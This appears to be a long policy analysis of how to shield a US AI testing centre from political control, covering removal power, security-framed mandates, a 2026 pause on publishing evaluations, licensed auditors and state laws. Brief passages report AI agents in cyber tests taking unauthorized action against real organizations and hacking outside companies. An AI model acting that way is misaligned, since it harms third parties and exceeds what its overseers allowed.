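The strongest argument against insulating a director is that voters choose a president to run the government, and they should be able to change who holds public power by changing the president. Roberts wrote in the FTC case that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law group, Caruso (2026) complained that protected officials could set policy and judge disputes "with no meaningful check on their power."

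Experience gives the objection some weight. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey owed his FTC seat more to party loyalty and ties to the timber industry than to expertise, yet the Court's 1935 decision treated his commission as a body of neutral experts. Protection from removal can therefore keep a partisan in office as easily as a scientist. A director appointed by an outgoing president in January 2037 could obstruct the newly elected government for five years. Insulated officials would also still need money from Congress, so they may only exchange the president's political control for that of Congress.

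Supporters can reply that measuring something differs from deciding what to do about it. Whether to restrict exports of a model that helps hackers is a political choice that voters are entitled to reverse, but how often the model breaks into a test network does not depend on who won the election. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise reports job figures but has no say over taxes or interest rates. Accurate figures also help voters hold politicians to account, and a president who can fire the commissioner can weaken that evidence.

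The distinction is less clear in practice. Lawfare recounts that at a Senate hearing during the 1970s debate over the FBI, a speaker quoted Professor Milton Lowenthal's view that law enforcement "necessarily involves policy decisions, selectivity, and value judgments." Testing AI models also involves such judgments. Someone has to decide whether to spend the next month on biological weapons or on discrimination in hiring, whether to test American models as rigorously as Chinese ones, how much help to an attacker counts as dangerous, and whether to describe a given success rate as "limited" or "significant." A protected director could pursue a political agenda through these choices without falsifying anything.

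The best approach is to protect only part of the director's job from political control. Elected officials and their appointees should set the center's priorities through written instructions that Congress and the public can read. The director should decide how to run each test, when the evidence supports a conclusion and what goes in the report. A new administration could then legitimately move the center from fairness testing to cybersecurity, as the Trump administration did in 2025, but it could not order staff to change or withhold a finding because the White House disliked it. Even Gorsuch, who joined the ruling against the FTC, wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing," though he was concerned about the lawmaking and judicial power that presidents would now control.

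Under this division, a secretary who loses confidence in the center's director could still remove them after giving notice and reasons, and a career scientist would run the center in the meantime. Completed results would come out on schedule whoever was in charge.

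## Mandates framed around national security

Legal protection for a director's findings works only if a president respects it or a court enforces it. A testing center can also seek political protection by doing work that both parties want done. Its supporters describe the work as defense against cyberattacks, biological weapons and Chinese technology, and drop subjects that one party associates with the other. A new president then has less reason to close the center, and members of Congress from both parties have a reason to object to interference. Britain and the United States gave their testing teams this kind of mandate in 2025, and both teams kept working. But a security mandate gives the White House and the intelligence agencies a stronger claim to control the results. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI, the U.S. team, to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

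### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to commit cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, the US vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain wanted good relations with the new administration in Washington, which may explain the timing better than British politics does.

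The American change followed in June. The Commerce Department's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), called the renamed center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science." Lutnick's complaint about regulation "under the guise of national security," quoted by CIO Dive, seemed at odds with the center's largely national security mission. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, found the language somewhat contradictory because the center was supposed to uphold security standards without letting them limit innovators. The ambiguity may have helped the center, since companies could expect less regulation while lawmakers worried about China could expect more scrutiny.

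According to the mission text on the NIST website, the center also looks for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and tracks how widely people adopt foreign models. H.R. 9363, the House bill to codify the center, goes further and replaces "Standards" with "Security" in the center's name. In the June 2026 House text, the center's first activity is to measure risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks," and the text does not contain the words "safety" or "bias."

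| Body or bill | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2023: misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of human control | 2025: weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with no focus on bias |
| US center | 2023–24: risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, plus ways to authenticate AI-generated content | 2025: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and foreign adversaries' systems |
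| House bill | 2024: robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems | 2026: national and economic security |

### What the new wording dropped

The American mission no longer covers individual rights and does not mention discrimination, privacy, or fake images and video. The administration also removed these subjects from related work. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had stopped asking the institute's outside research partners for skills in AI safety and fairness, and had told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guide to managing AI risks.

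The center's own testing changed much less. NIST's list of the institute's work in 2024 includes a joint test of an unreleased model with its British counterpart, covering biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institute had therefore concentrated on security risks before it was renamed, and its tests of frontier models had hardly begun to address the goals in the bias and rights language. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the renamed center would still evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems, with more attention to their commercial potential.

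Britain's institute has interpreted its new name loosely. It still studies how AI persuades people and how users become emotionally reliant on chatbots, which are more social questions than security ones. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

The center loses some potential allies under the narrower mandate. Civil rights groups and labor unions had a reason to defend a body that might one day test hiring software for discrimination, but they have little stake in one that measures hacking skill. Exchanging a broad but fairly weak group of supporters for a smaller one with more influence in Washington probably helps the center under a Republican president. A Democratic administration might want the dropped subjects restored, and the center would then have to change its mission again.

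### Whether the framing won the support

The center survived a change of president, and the House committee approved the bill 29–0. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a stronger center, saw the new name as proof that the strategy worked. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that keeping the core mission under a new name reflected support from both parties, industry and the public.

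The American institute had the same support while "Safety" was still in its title. In 2024, a similar House bill won the same committee's approval and the leading AI companies' endorsement, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements. Britain's institute, founded under a Conservative prime minister, kept its old name after Labour won the July 2024 election, and the Labour government renamed it seven months later. Neither case shows that the word "Security" was necessary. However, the American institute faced a president hostile to the old vocabulary, and dropping it gave Lutnick a way to keep the staff while claiming to have reformed the institute.

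Alarm about new models' hacking ability explains the surge of interest in 2026 better than the national security framing does. CAISI had a security mission for almost a year before the government signed new testing agreements in May 2026. Anthropic had revealed its Mythos model in April. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), published the day before the agreements, reported that the administration seemed to be reconsidering its hard line against safety measures "in a post-Mythos world." The White House cyber office had just held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the risks. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

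The administration's request for a larger CAISI budget is better evidence that the framing helped, because officials draft a president's budget over many months and probably settled on the increase before Mythos appeared. Congress has not agreed to the increase.

CISA is the clearest counterexample, because it lost a third of its staff even though defending government networks is undisputedly national security work. The White House had accused it of censorship over its earlier work on false claims about elections. If that hostility drove the cuts, a security label protects an agency only when its opponents believe it has stayed out of disputes about speech. Leaving bias and misinformation out of CAISI's mandate may therefore have protected it more than adding weapons and China did.

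### The executive order of June 2, 2026

A drawback of treating AI model testing as national security work is that national security agencies can reasonably ask to run it. Executive Order 14409 gave them that role.

Most of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, concerns defending government computer systems and finding software flaws. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse, with help from the AI industry, to find flaws and distribute repairs. The section on new models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build two things.

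One was a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model in development met that definition. If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. The order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory license or require government approval before release.

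The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, and this is the center's only way to take part. Yet the center was already doing much of this work. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group the job CAISI already had, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Gizmodo.

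The order does not require anyone to stop publishing unclassified evaluations either. The three agencies are to share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The latter phrase most naturally refers to deciding which models are covered, but Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took it to mean that the director also decides when sharing is appropriate. On either reading, the order does not provide for releasing the assessments to the general public.

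CISA was one of the agencies that had to build the tests, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's gutting of agencies undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's newest model in the same month.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. According to Gizmodo, the Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to growing concern that Mythos and similar models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The Journal described the order as a win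 for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming the instruction or giving a reason for it. No text of the instruction has become public, so its exact scope, and whether anyone set an end date, are known only from what officials told reporters anonymously.

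There is a reasonable case for a short pause in publishing. A report that ranks models by hacking ability can help criminals choose the most capable one, and a government building a classified testing system might want to decide what is secret before publishing more. But this case became harder to defend in July, when CAISI released two assessments of Chinese open-weight models, whose developers cannot supervise how people use them.

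CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8 and published its findings nine days later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking ability similar to an Anthropic model's from February. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

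The second assessment, of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was a joint project with the British institute, published only a week after the model's release. One test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off. The public could therefore learn from the assessment, at least in aggregate, how far American models could get in such an attack, and criminals could learn that Kimi K3's safeguards would not stop them from trying one.

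Either the instruction never covered Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them. Both explanations fit a pattern that began before the order. The institute published tests of unreleased American models in 2024, but the model evaluations NIST has posted in 2026 are all of Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The public was already receiving little information about American models, and the June instruction made it harder to resume publishing test results for them.

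### Questions from Congress

The first known protest from Congress came from a Republican. On June 26 Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." Budd accepted the NSA's role and proposed that it work together with CAISI. Budd's main argument was about competition, and he credited CAISI with showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and with exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid them. He also argued that open findings help the outside researchers and companies that build their own tests.

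The letter is some of the best evidence for the security framing, because in it a Republican senator objected to a Republican White House's decision on the basis of the center's record on China. However, its request was modest, and it did not restore regular publication.

In August the Democrat Ro Khanna also cited competition with China. He asked Lutnick about the center's leadership and asked him to justify the block on publishing and the removal of the testing agreements from the department's website, with answers due by September 1. He also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda or censor their answers. The president's AI Action Plan had directed the center to study this and publish the results "as appropriate." CAISI had done so in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading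 party narratives about four times as often as American models did.

The published findings on GLM-5.2 include no such result, and neither does the Kimi K3 assessment, although that was a preliminary study limited to hacking. If officials did tell CAISI to leave this subject out, a security mandate failed to protect work that the president's plan had assigned. Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, but no answer appears to be public.

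### Where publication stood in December

The stated reason for the pause should no longer have applied after early August, since the White House finished the testing framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed companies on it three days later. Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, and that companies outside the briefing would face a hard choice about joining if the White House kept it private. The framework was still secret in September, when the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the records, reached an agreement with the administration. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

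CAISI has continued to publish advice on testing models. In late November, NIST invited comments until February 22, 2027, on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft guidance for measuring uplift, or how much better people perform a task with AI help than without it. The center also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. An outside laboratory can use these methods to run its own study, but it still cannot learn the results of the government's studies.

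As of December 5, the latest model evaluation in NIST's list of AI news was the Kimi K3 assessment of July 23. CAISI published three evaluations in the twelve weeks up to July 23 and none in the nineteen weeks after. The June instruction may not be the only cause. Chris Fall's resignation as director became public three days before the Kimi K3 assessment came out, and a small team without a permanent head might publish less even without an instruction to stop.

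### Influence or independence

The halt is relevant to the dispute over the center's closer ties to the White House. Those ties could give the center influence or put its findings under political control, and most of the events of 2026 are consistent with both views.

| Event | If closeness brings influence | If closeness brings control |
|---|---|---|
| June: halt on publishing | Officials wanted consistent rules while they built the new testing process | Officials can keep an awkward finding from the public |
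| July: reports on Chinese models | The center can still publish where security allows | Officials allow results that embarrass a rival |
| August: unpublished framework | The center's methods shape tests across the government | Outsiders cannot check what companies agreed to |
| October: plan to move three officials | The center's experts reach decision-makers directly | One of their new supervisors had ordered the halt |

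The expected influence has not yet appeared. The center had no part in the Mythos decisions, the executive order gave it no role, and one of the two officials who were to supervise the transferred staff lost his job in November.

The evidence of control is stronger, but it concerns withheld evaluations, and no one has shown that the White House changed a result. Withholding may still do as much damage over time, because readers who know that officials choose which evaluations to release have less reason to trust the favorable ones. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" carry out policy. The same story compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public.

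Publication matters more when companies supervise themselves. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their systems had hacked outside companies during testing. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argued from these incidents that powerful systems need consistent checks against interpretable public safety benchmarks. Taylor, who helped establish the center at NIST and now runs Axiomatic AI, warned that AI capabilities are growing faster than the ability to verify them. Classified benchmarks can inform the NSA, but hospitals and state governments can't use them to decide which model to buy.

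A security mandate does not have to produce secrecy. Britain's institute has had "Security" in its name since early 2025 and still publishes evaluations, even though it too is part of a government department and has no founding statute. The two governments differ in how their leaders have treated the results. Under a security mandate, leaders decide whether to publish unless the law requires it, and H.R. 9363 makes publication optional.

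The Kimi K3 assessment suggests what such a duty could require. It gave success rates, described the tests and warned that the safeguards had failed, without including any of the attacks. The center could publish the same kind of summary for an American model once the developer has had time to fix the worst flaws.

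## Testing capacity outside the executive branch

The officials who decide whether CAISI publishes an evaluation all answer to the president. Some proposals would therefore spread testing among groups that do not, such as private auditors, congressional staff and state governments. A president who wanted less testing would then have to stop several groups at once, and could not give orders to some of them.

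The newest federal arrangement of this kind is a voluntary agreement with the White House under which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A later administration could let the pledges lapse without repealing anything.

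### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require outside audits. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no later action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to audit AI developers.

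| | Yearly compliance audit | Licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who does it | Any competent outsider with no financial tie to the company | A licensed verifier |
| Main question | Does the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the company's handling of risk good enough? |
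| Frequency | Once a year | At least every six months |
| First due | One year after enactment | One year after the department licenses a verifier with room for clients |

Under the bill, a company's handling of risk is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Private auditors would have to weigh a model's usefulness against a small chance of mass death, a judgment that elected officials would normally make.

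An applicant for a license would submit its proposed tests and methods to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Verifiers would have good reason to report problems, because they would lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to pose unacceptable risks, unless they had reported the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

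Licensed verifiers would have a reason to be lenient, because the developers they assess would choose and pay them. The bill forbids companies to tie a compliance auditor's fee to the result, but it leaves conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the under secretary. It does not stop a company from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one.

Each assessment would go to the under secretary and the company at the same time, and the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. This is the bill's greatest advantage over a government testing center. In June 2026 officials could stop CAISI's reports by instructing its staff, but under the bill the duty to publish would fall on the company, and breaking it could cost up to $1 million a day. However, the company would make the initial redactions, and the under secretary would settle any dispute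 over them.

The bill would require less publicity for the most urgent findings. If a verifier outside the government learned that an earlier favorable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the under secretary and the company, but nobody would have to publish that report. If the danger was imminent, the verifier would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The secretary's order would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

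### If the Commerce Department stops licensing

The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, is a fair summary of the bill's provisions for the office. The bill creates the under secretary's position in a single line of its definitions and authorizes no money for licensing. Developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of registration.

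The starting date in the table's last row is the weakest point. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules but no deadline for granting a license, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin only after it granted its first license. An under secretary who rejected every applicant could postpone the assessments indefinitely.

Even a willing department would be slow to set up the system. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the rules would be due on June 30. If the first license followed six months later, developers would have until January 1, 2029, to hire a verifier, less than three weeks before a new president takes office. The new administration would inherit a system that had produced few assessments, if any.

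Once verifiers were at work, stopping them would take more effort. The under secretary would need a stated ground to revoke a license, and a verifier could challenge the decision in court. One ground is that technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete, which an unfriendly official could claim about almost any AI test after a year or two. The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the spending and computing thresholds by regulation. A court could strike down an increase that exempted companies whose models still posed catastrophic risks.

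State attorneys general would provide a partial safeguard. Those who opted in would receive the assessments, including the urgent ones, and could sue developers who broke the rules. But the under secretary "may", but need not, write the procedures for opting in. The US attorney general could also freeze a state's lawsuit by suing the same company over the same violation.

The yearly compliance audit would be much less vulnerable to a hostile department because it needs no license and begins on a fixed date. But the auditor would check only whether the company had kept its own promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

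Congress could repair the licensing system by setting a date for the first assessments and treating an application as approved if the department does not answer within, say, 120 days. Automatic approval might let in some poor auditors, but the department could still revoke their licenses.

### A clearinghouse between companies and auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse for audits of AI companies. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and choose the auditor for each job. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

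Under this arrangement, a company could not punish a strict auditor by taking its business elsewhere. That matters more in AI than in most industries because there are only about five frontier developers, so an auditor that annoyed one of them could lose a fifth of the market. Shared funding would also help new auditing firms survive until they had enough work.

Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic's policy framework calls for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against companies shopping for auditors. An earlier plan, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would put an independent manager in charge of the money, partly because antitrust law can cause trouble when competitors pool resources.

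The opt-in fee is a weakness because a company with something to hide could stay out, and a member that disliked its assigned auditor could leave. OpenAI or Google might join to reassure customers and insurers, but the clearinghouse would have the least influence over the companies that most needed oversight. Congress could fix this by making payment a condition of selling models to the federal government, or by attaching the clearinghouse to a compulsory audit like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

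Garcia and Siegel Singh want the clearinghouse partly because recent Supreme Court decisions, including one that let President Trump fire a trade commissioner, have made federal agencies less independent. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same problem if the president or a cabinet secretary could dismiss its leaders.

The federation's comparison with financial auditing shows how a testing body's work could continue while control of it changes with the presidency. Congress created an accounting oversight board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies. Compulsory fees fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, months after Joe Biden took office. In 2025, months after Trump returned to office, the SEC's new chair asked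 Erica Williams, who then led the board, to step down, and she did. Inspections continued both times, and fees and private auditors kept the work going.

### OpenAI's plan for dividing the work

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 policy blueprint, would keep the most sensitive testing in government and leave the rest to outsiders. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models for CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would also certify private assessors to periodically examine areas such as security and how companies use their models internally. A separate outside auditor would check each year that a developer had followed the rules.

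OpenAI argues that pre-release tests should stay in CAISI because the government has assets that no private company can copy, including classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

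A hostile administration could easily exploit that deadline rule by leaving CAISI in place, cutting its staff, and letting every deadline pass. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that ordinary overload would cause the same problem, because the requirement binds least when the evaluator has the least capacity. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would give companies a reason to lobby for a well-staffed CAISI, since a weak one would delay their products.

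One clause in the blueprint would require developers, rather than CAISI, to disclose the findings and explain how they had responded, so officials could not suppress an unfavorable result by telling CAISI to stay silent. Such a rule would be easy to add to H.R. 9363, and OpenAI's support would make it harder for industry to oppose.

### Congress's own experts

Congress could also hire testers itself. Its main investigative body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits federal programs and has a team of scientists and engineers who assess new technologies. The president nominates the GAO's head, the comptroller general, to a single 15-year term, but only Congress can remove that person, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for stated reasons.

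This independence has protected the GAO from pressure by the executive. In May 2025 the GAO turned away the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, saying that the GAO is part of the legislative branch. Its independence offers less protection from Congress. That summer, while the GAO was investigating whether the administration had illegally withheld money, House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by almost half, though Congress eventually kept the budget about level.

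The Constitution limits what the GAO could do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO could therefore test models that companies volunteer or that anyone can download, and report to Congress, but it could not license auditors or force a developer to hand over a model. The FRONTIER Act gives it the smaller job of reporting each year on how many licensed verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the industry.

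Reviewing CAISI's unpublished work would be cheaper and more useful. The GAO already has a legal right to most agency records. Congress could direct it to examine every completed evaluation once a year and tell the committees which ones officials had withheld and why. That would require a few specialists with clearances rather than a second testing center.

Some reformers would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from 1972 to 1995. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it, and its studies had a good reputation. Republicans ended its funding soon after they won the House in the 1994 election. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it would need only an appropriation to reopen. Its closure shows that a new majority can defund an office under Congress, even if the office is protected from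 a new president. The office wrote policy studies and ran no tests, so a revived version would need a different kind of staff to test AI systems.

### The Register of Copyrights

A president can have influence over an office even if it is in the legislative branch. The US Copyright Office, for example, is part of the Library of Congress. The president appoints the librarian with the Senate's consent, and the librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office.

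In May 2025 Trump fired the librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. The Copyright Office then released an advance version of a report on AI training, which concluded that some commercial uses of copyrighted works to train models would probably not qualify as fair use. Two days after Hayden's dismissal, the White House personnel office emailed the register of copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, that her job was over, "effective immediately." SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Supreme Court, reported that Trump allegedly disagreed with the report's recommendations. The timing supports the explanation that this disagreement led to Perlmutter's firing, but Hayden's earlier dismissal suggests that the White House may have wanted control of the whole library anyway.

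Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, sued over her firing. A trial judge refused to reinstate her while the case went on, but an appeals court did so in September 2025 by two votes to one. Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025) reported that Judge Justin Walker, in dissent, compared the case with others in which the Supreme Court had let Trump remove officers who exercise executive power. The administration argued that the register "wields executive power" by regulating copyright, despite the office's ties to Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Won't Immediately Let Trump Fire Copyright Office Head*.

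The Supreme Court waited until it had decided the trade commission and Federal Reserve cases, then let Perlmutter stay for now on June 30, 2026. The Court said its order was "not a ruling on the merits" (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*, 2026). The two-sentence order left open whether a president can remove officials within the library (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). In early July, the trial judge asked both sides for further arguments (Reid, *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, 2026).

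Perlmutter has done better than most of the officials Trump has dismissed, but she still lost four months in the job and spent more than a year unsure whether she would keep it. Her case suggests that an AI testing body should go in the GAO rather than the Library of Congress, because a president who fires the librarian can try to install a replacement with power over everyone below. The Congressional Research Service has the same weakness because it is part of the library. The body should also have no power to regulate, since regulatory power was the basis of the administration's best argument against Perlmutter.

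### The states

State governments are the outside bodies hardest for a president to control, and three large states already have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Illinois is the only one of the three that also requires audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of whether licensed verifiers would work.

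None of these laws requires a state to test models itself. They are valuable because they require companies to keep records, hire auditors and report when a model causes harm, whatever the federal government does. If CAISI closed, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to send reports to California.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, welcomed the three laws but wanted states to go no further. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that states lack the experts and the access to classified systems for highly technical reviews. He is probably right about nuclear and chemical testing, but his argument is weaker for tests of hacking or deception, which universities and nonprofits already run without clearances. OpenAI would also benefit from having fewer regulators to satisfy.

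The FRONTIER Act would override much of this state law. Its sponsors want a single national standard to replace what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) calls a patchwork of state rules. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. A state might argue that duties already in its laws are not new, but the word is ambiguous enough that the question would almost certainly go to court. The June draft would have ended preemption after three years, but the July bill has no end date.

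The bill would also preempt state laws before the federal oversight replacing them began. The federal compliance audits would start a year after enactment, and the licensed assessments might never start. Khan had warned of the same gap in OpenAI's plan, which also calls for preemption. Although the bill is meant to spread oversight, it would remove state oversight, which is already independent of the president, and its own strongest part would depend on a Commerce Department appointee.

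Congress could avoid this by tying preemption of state laws to the licensing of verifiers. State laws would stay in force until the first licensed assessments were complete, and would revive if no verifier held a license for 90 days. If a hostile under secretary shut down licensing, California's laws would then apply again, and companies that had lobbied for one national standard would be among the first to object.

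Even under the bill's current text, states would keep one useful power, because they could still set rules for the AI systems they buy. California could refuse to buy any model that an independent tester had not examined, so a company that wanted the contract would have to submit its model for testing.

### What outside testing costs

Private auditors normally cannot see classified information, and the FRONTIER Act does not give them access to it. They could check that a company tests whether its models could help someone build nuclear weapons, but would struggle to judge whether the tests cover the right questions. That judgment would have to stay with the Energy Department and its laboratories, under officials who answer to the president. The parts of testing that matter most for mass-casualty weapons are therefore the hardest to insulate from political turnover through private auditing.

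Conflicts of interest are the best-known drawback. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned more from advising the company in 2000 than from auditing it. Khan listed the standard remedies as rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. The clearinghouse would provide the second. Without such rules, an audit can do harm by giving a company credibility it has not earned. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people." The FRONTIER Act raises this concern by shielding licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The shield makes it easier to attract auditors, who could never insure themselves against such a loss, but removes one of their main reasons to be careful.

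Some duplication is deliberate, since a backup is safest when it shares nothing with the original. But it requires staff who are scarce. Five large developers would need at least ten licensed assessments a year, on top of five compliance audits, CAISI's tests and the classified testing process. Khan doubted that a private industry was worth building for so few companies, and thought government assessors might be quicker to set up and harder for developers to influence. Khan seems right about speed, but was considering independence from the companies, and a government assessor would not be independent of the White House.

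Supporters of private verifiers, including the Foundation for American Innovation's newsletter Policy Gradients, argue that the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government does. If so, licensing verifiers could widen the gap, because they would recruit from the same small group of people as CAISI without being subject to federal pay limits.

If CAISI lost too many of its specialists, the government would be unable to judge the reports it received and would have to trust the verifiers or the companies. The under secretary would have to decide whether each applicant's tests were adequate, whether a verifier's methods had become obsolete and whether a company had blacked out too much. These questions are hard even for specialists, and it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, according to the Center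 for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, although the June draft had put the center's director in charge of licensing. Moving the job to an under secretary protects CAISI's scientists from the politics of licensing but leaves the licensing office without scientists. Congress could require CAISI to repeat part of one assessment from each verifier every year and publish how closely the results matched. This would maintain the center's skills and could expose verifiers that go easy on their clients.

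## How other countries have set up their AI institutes

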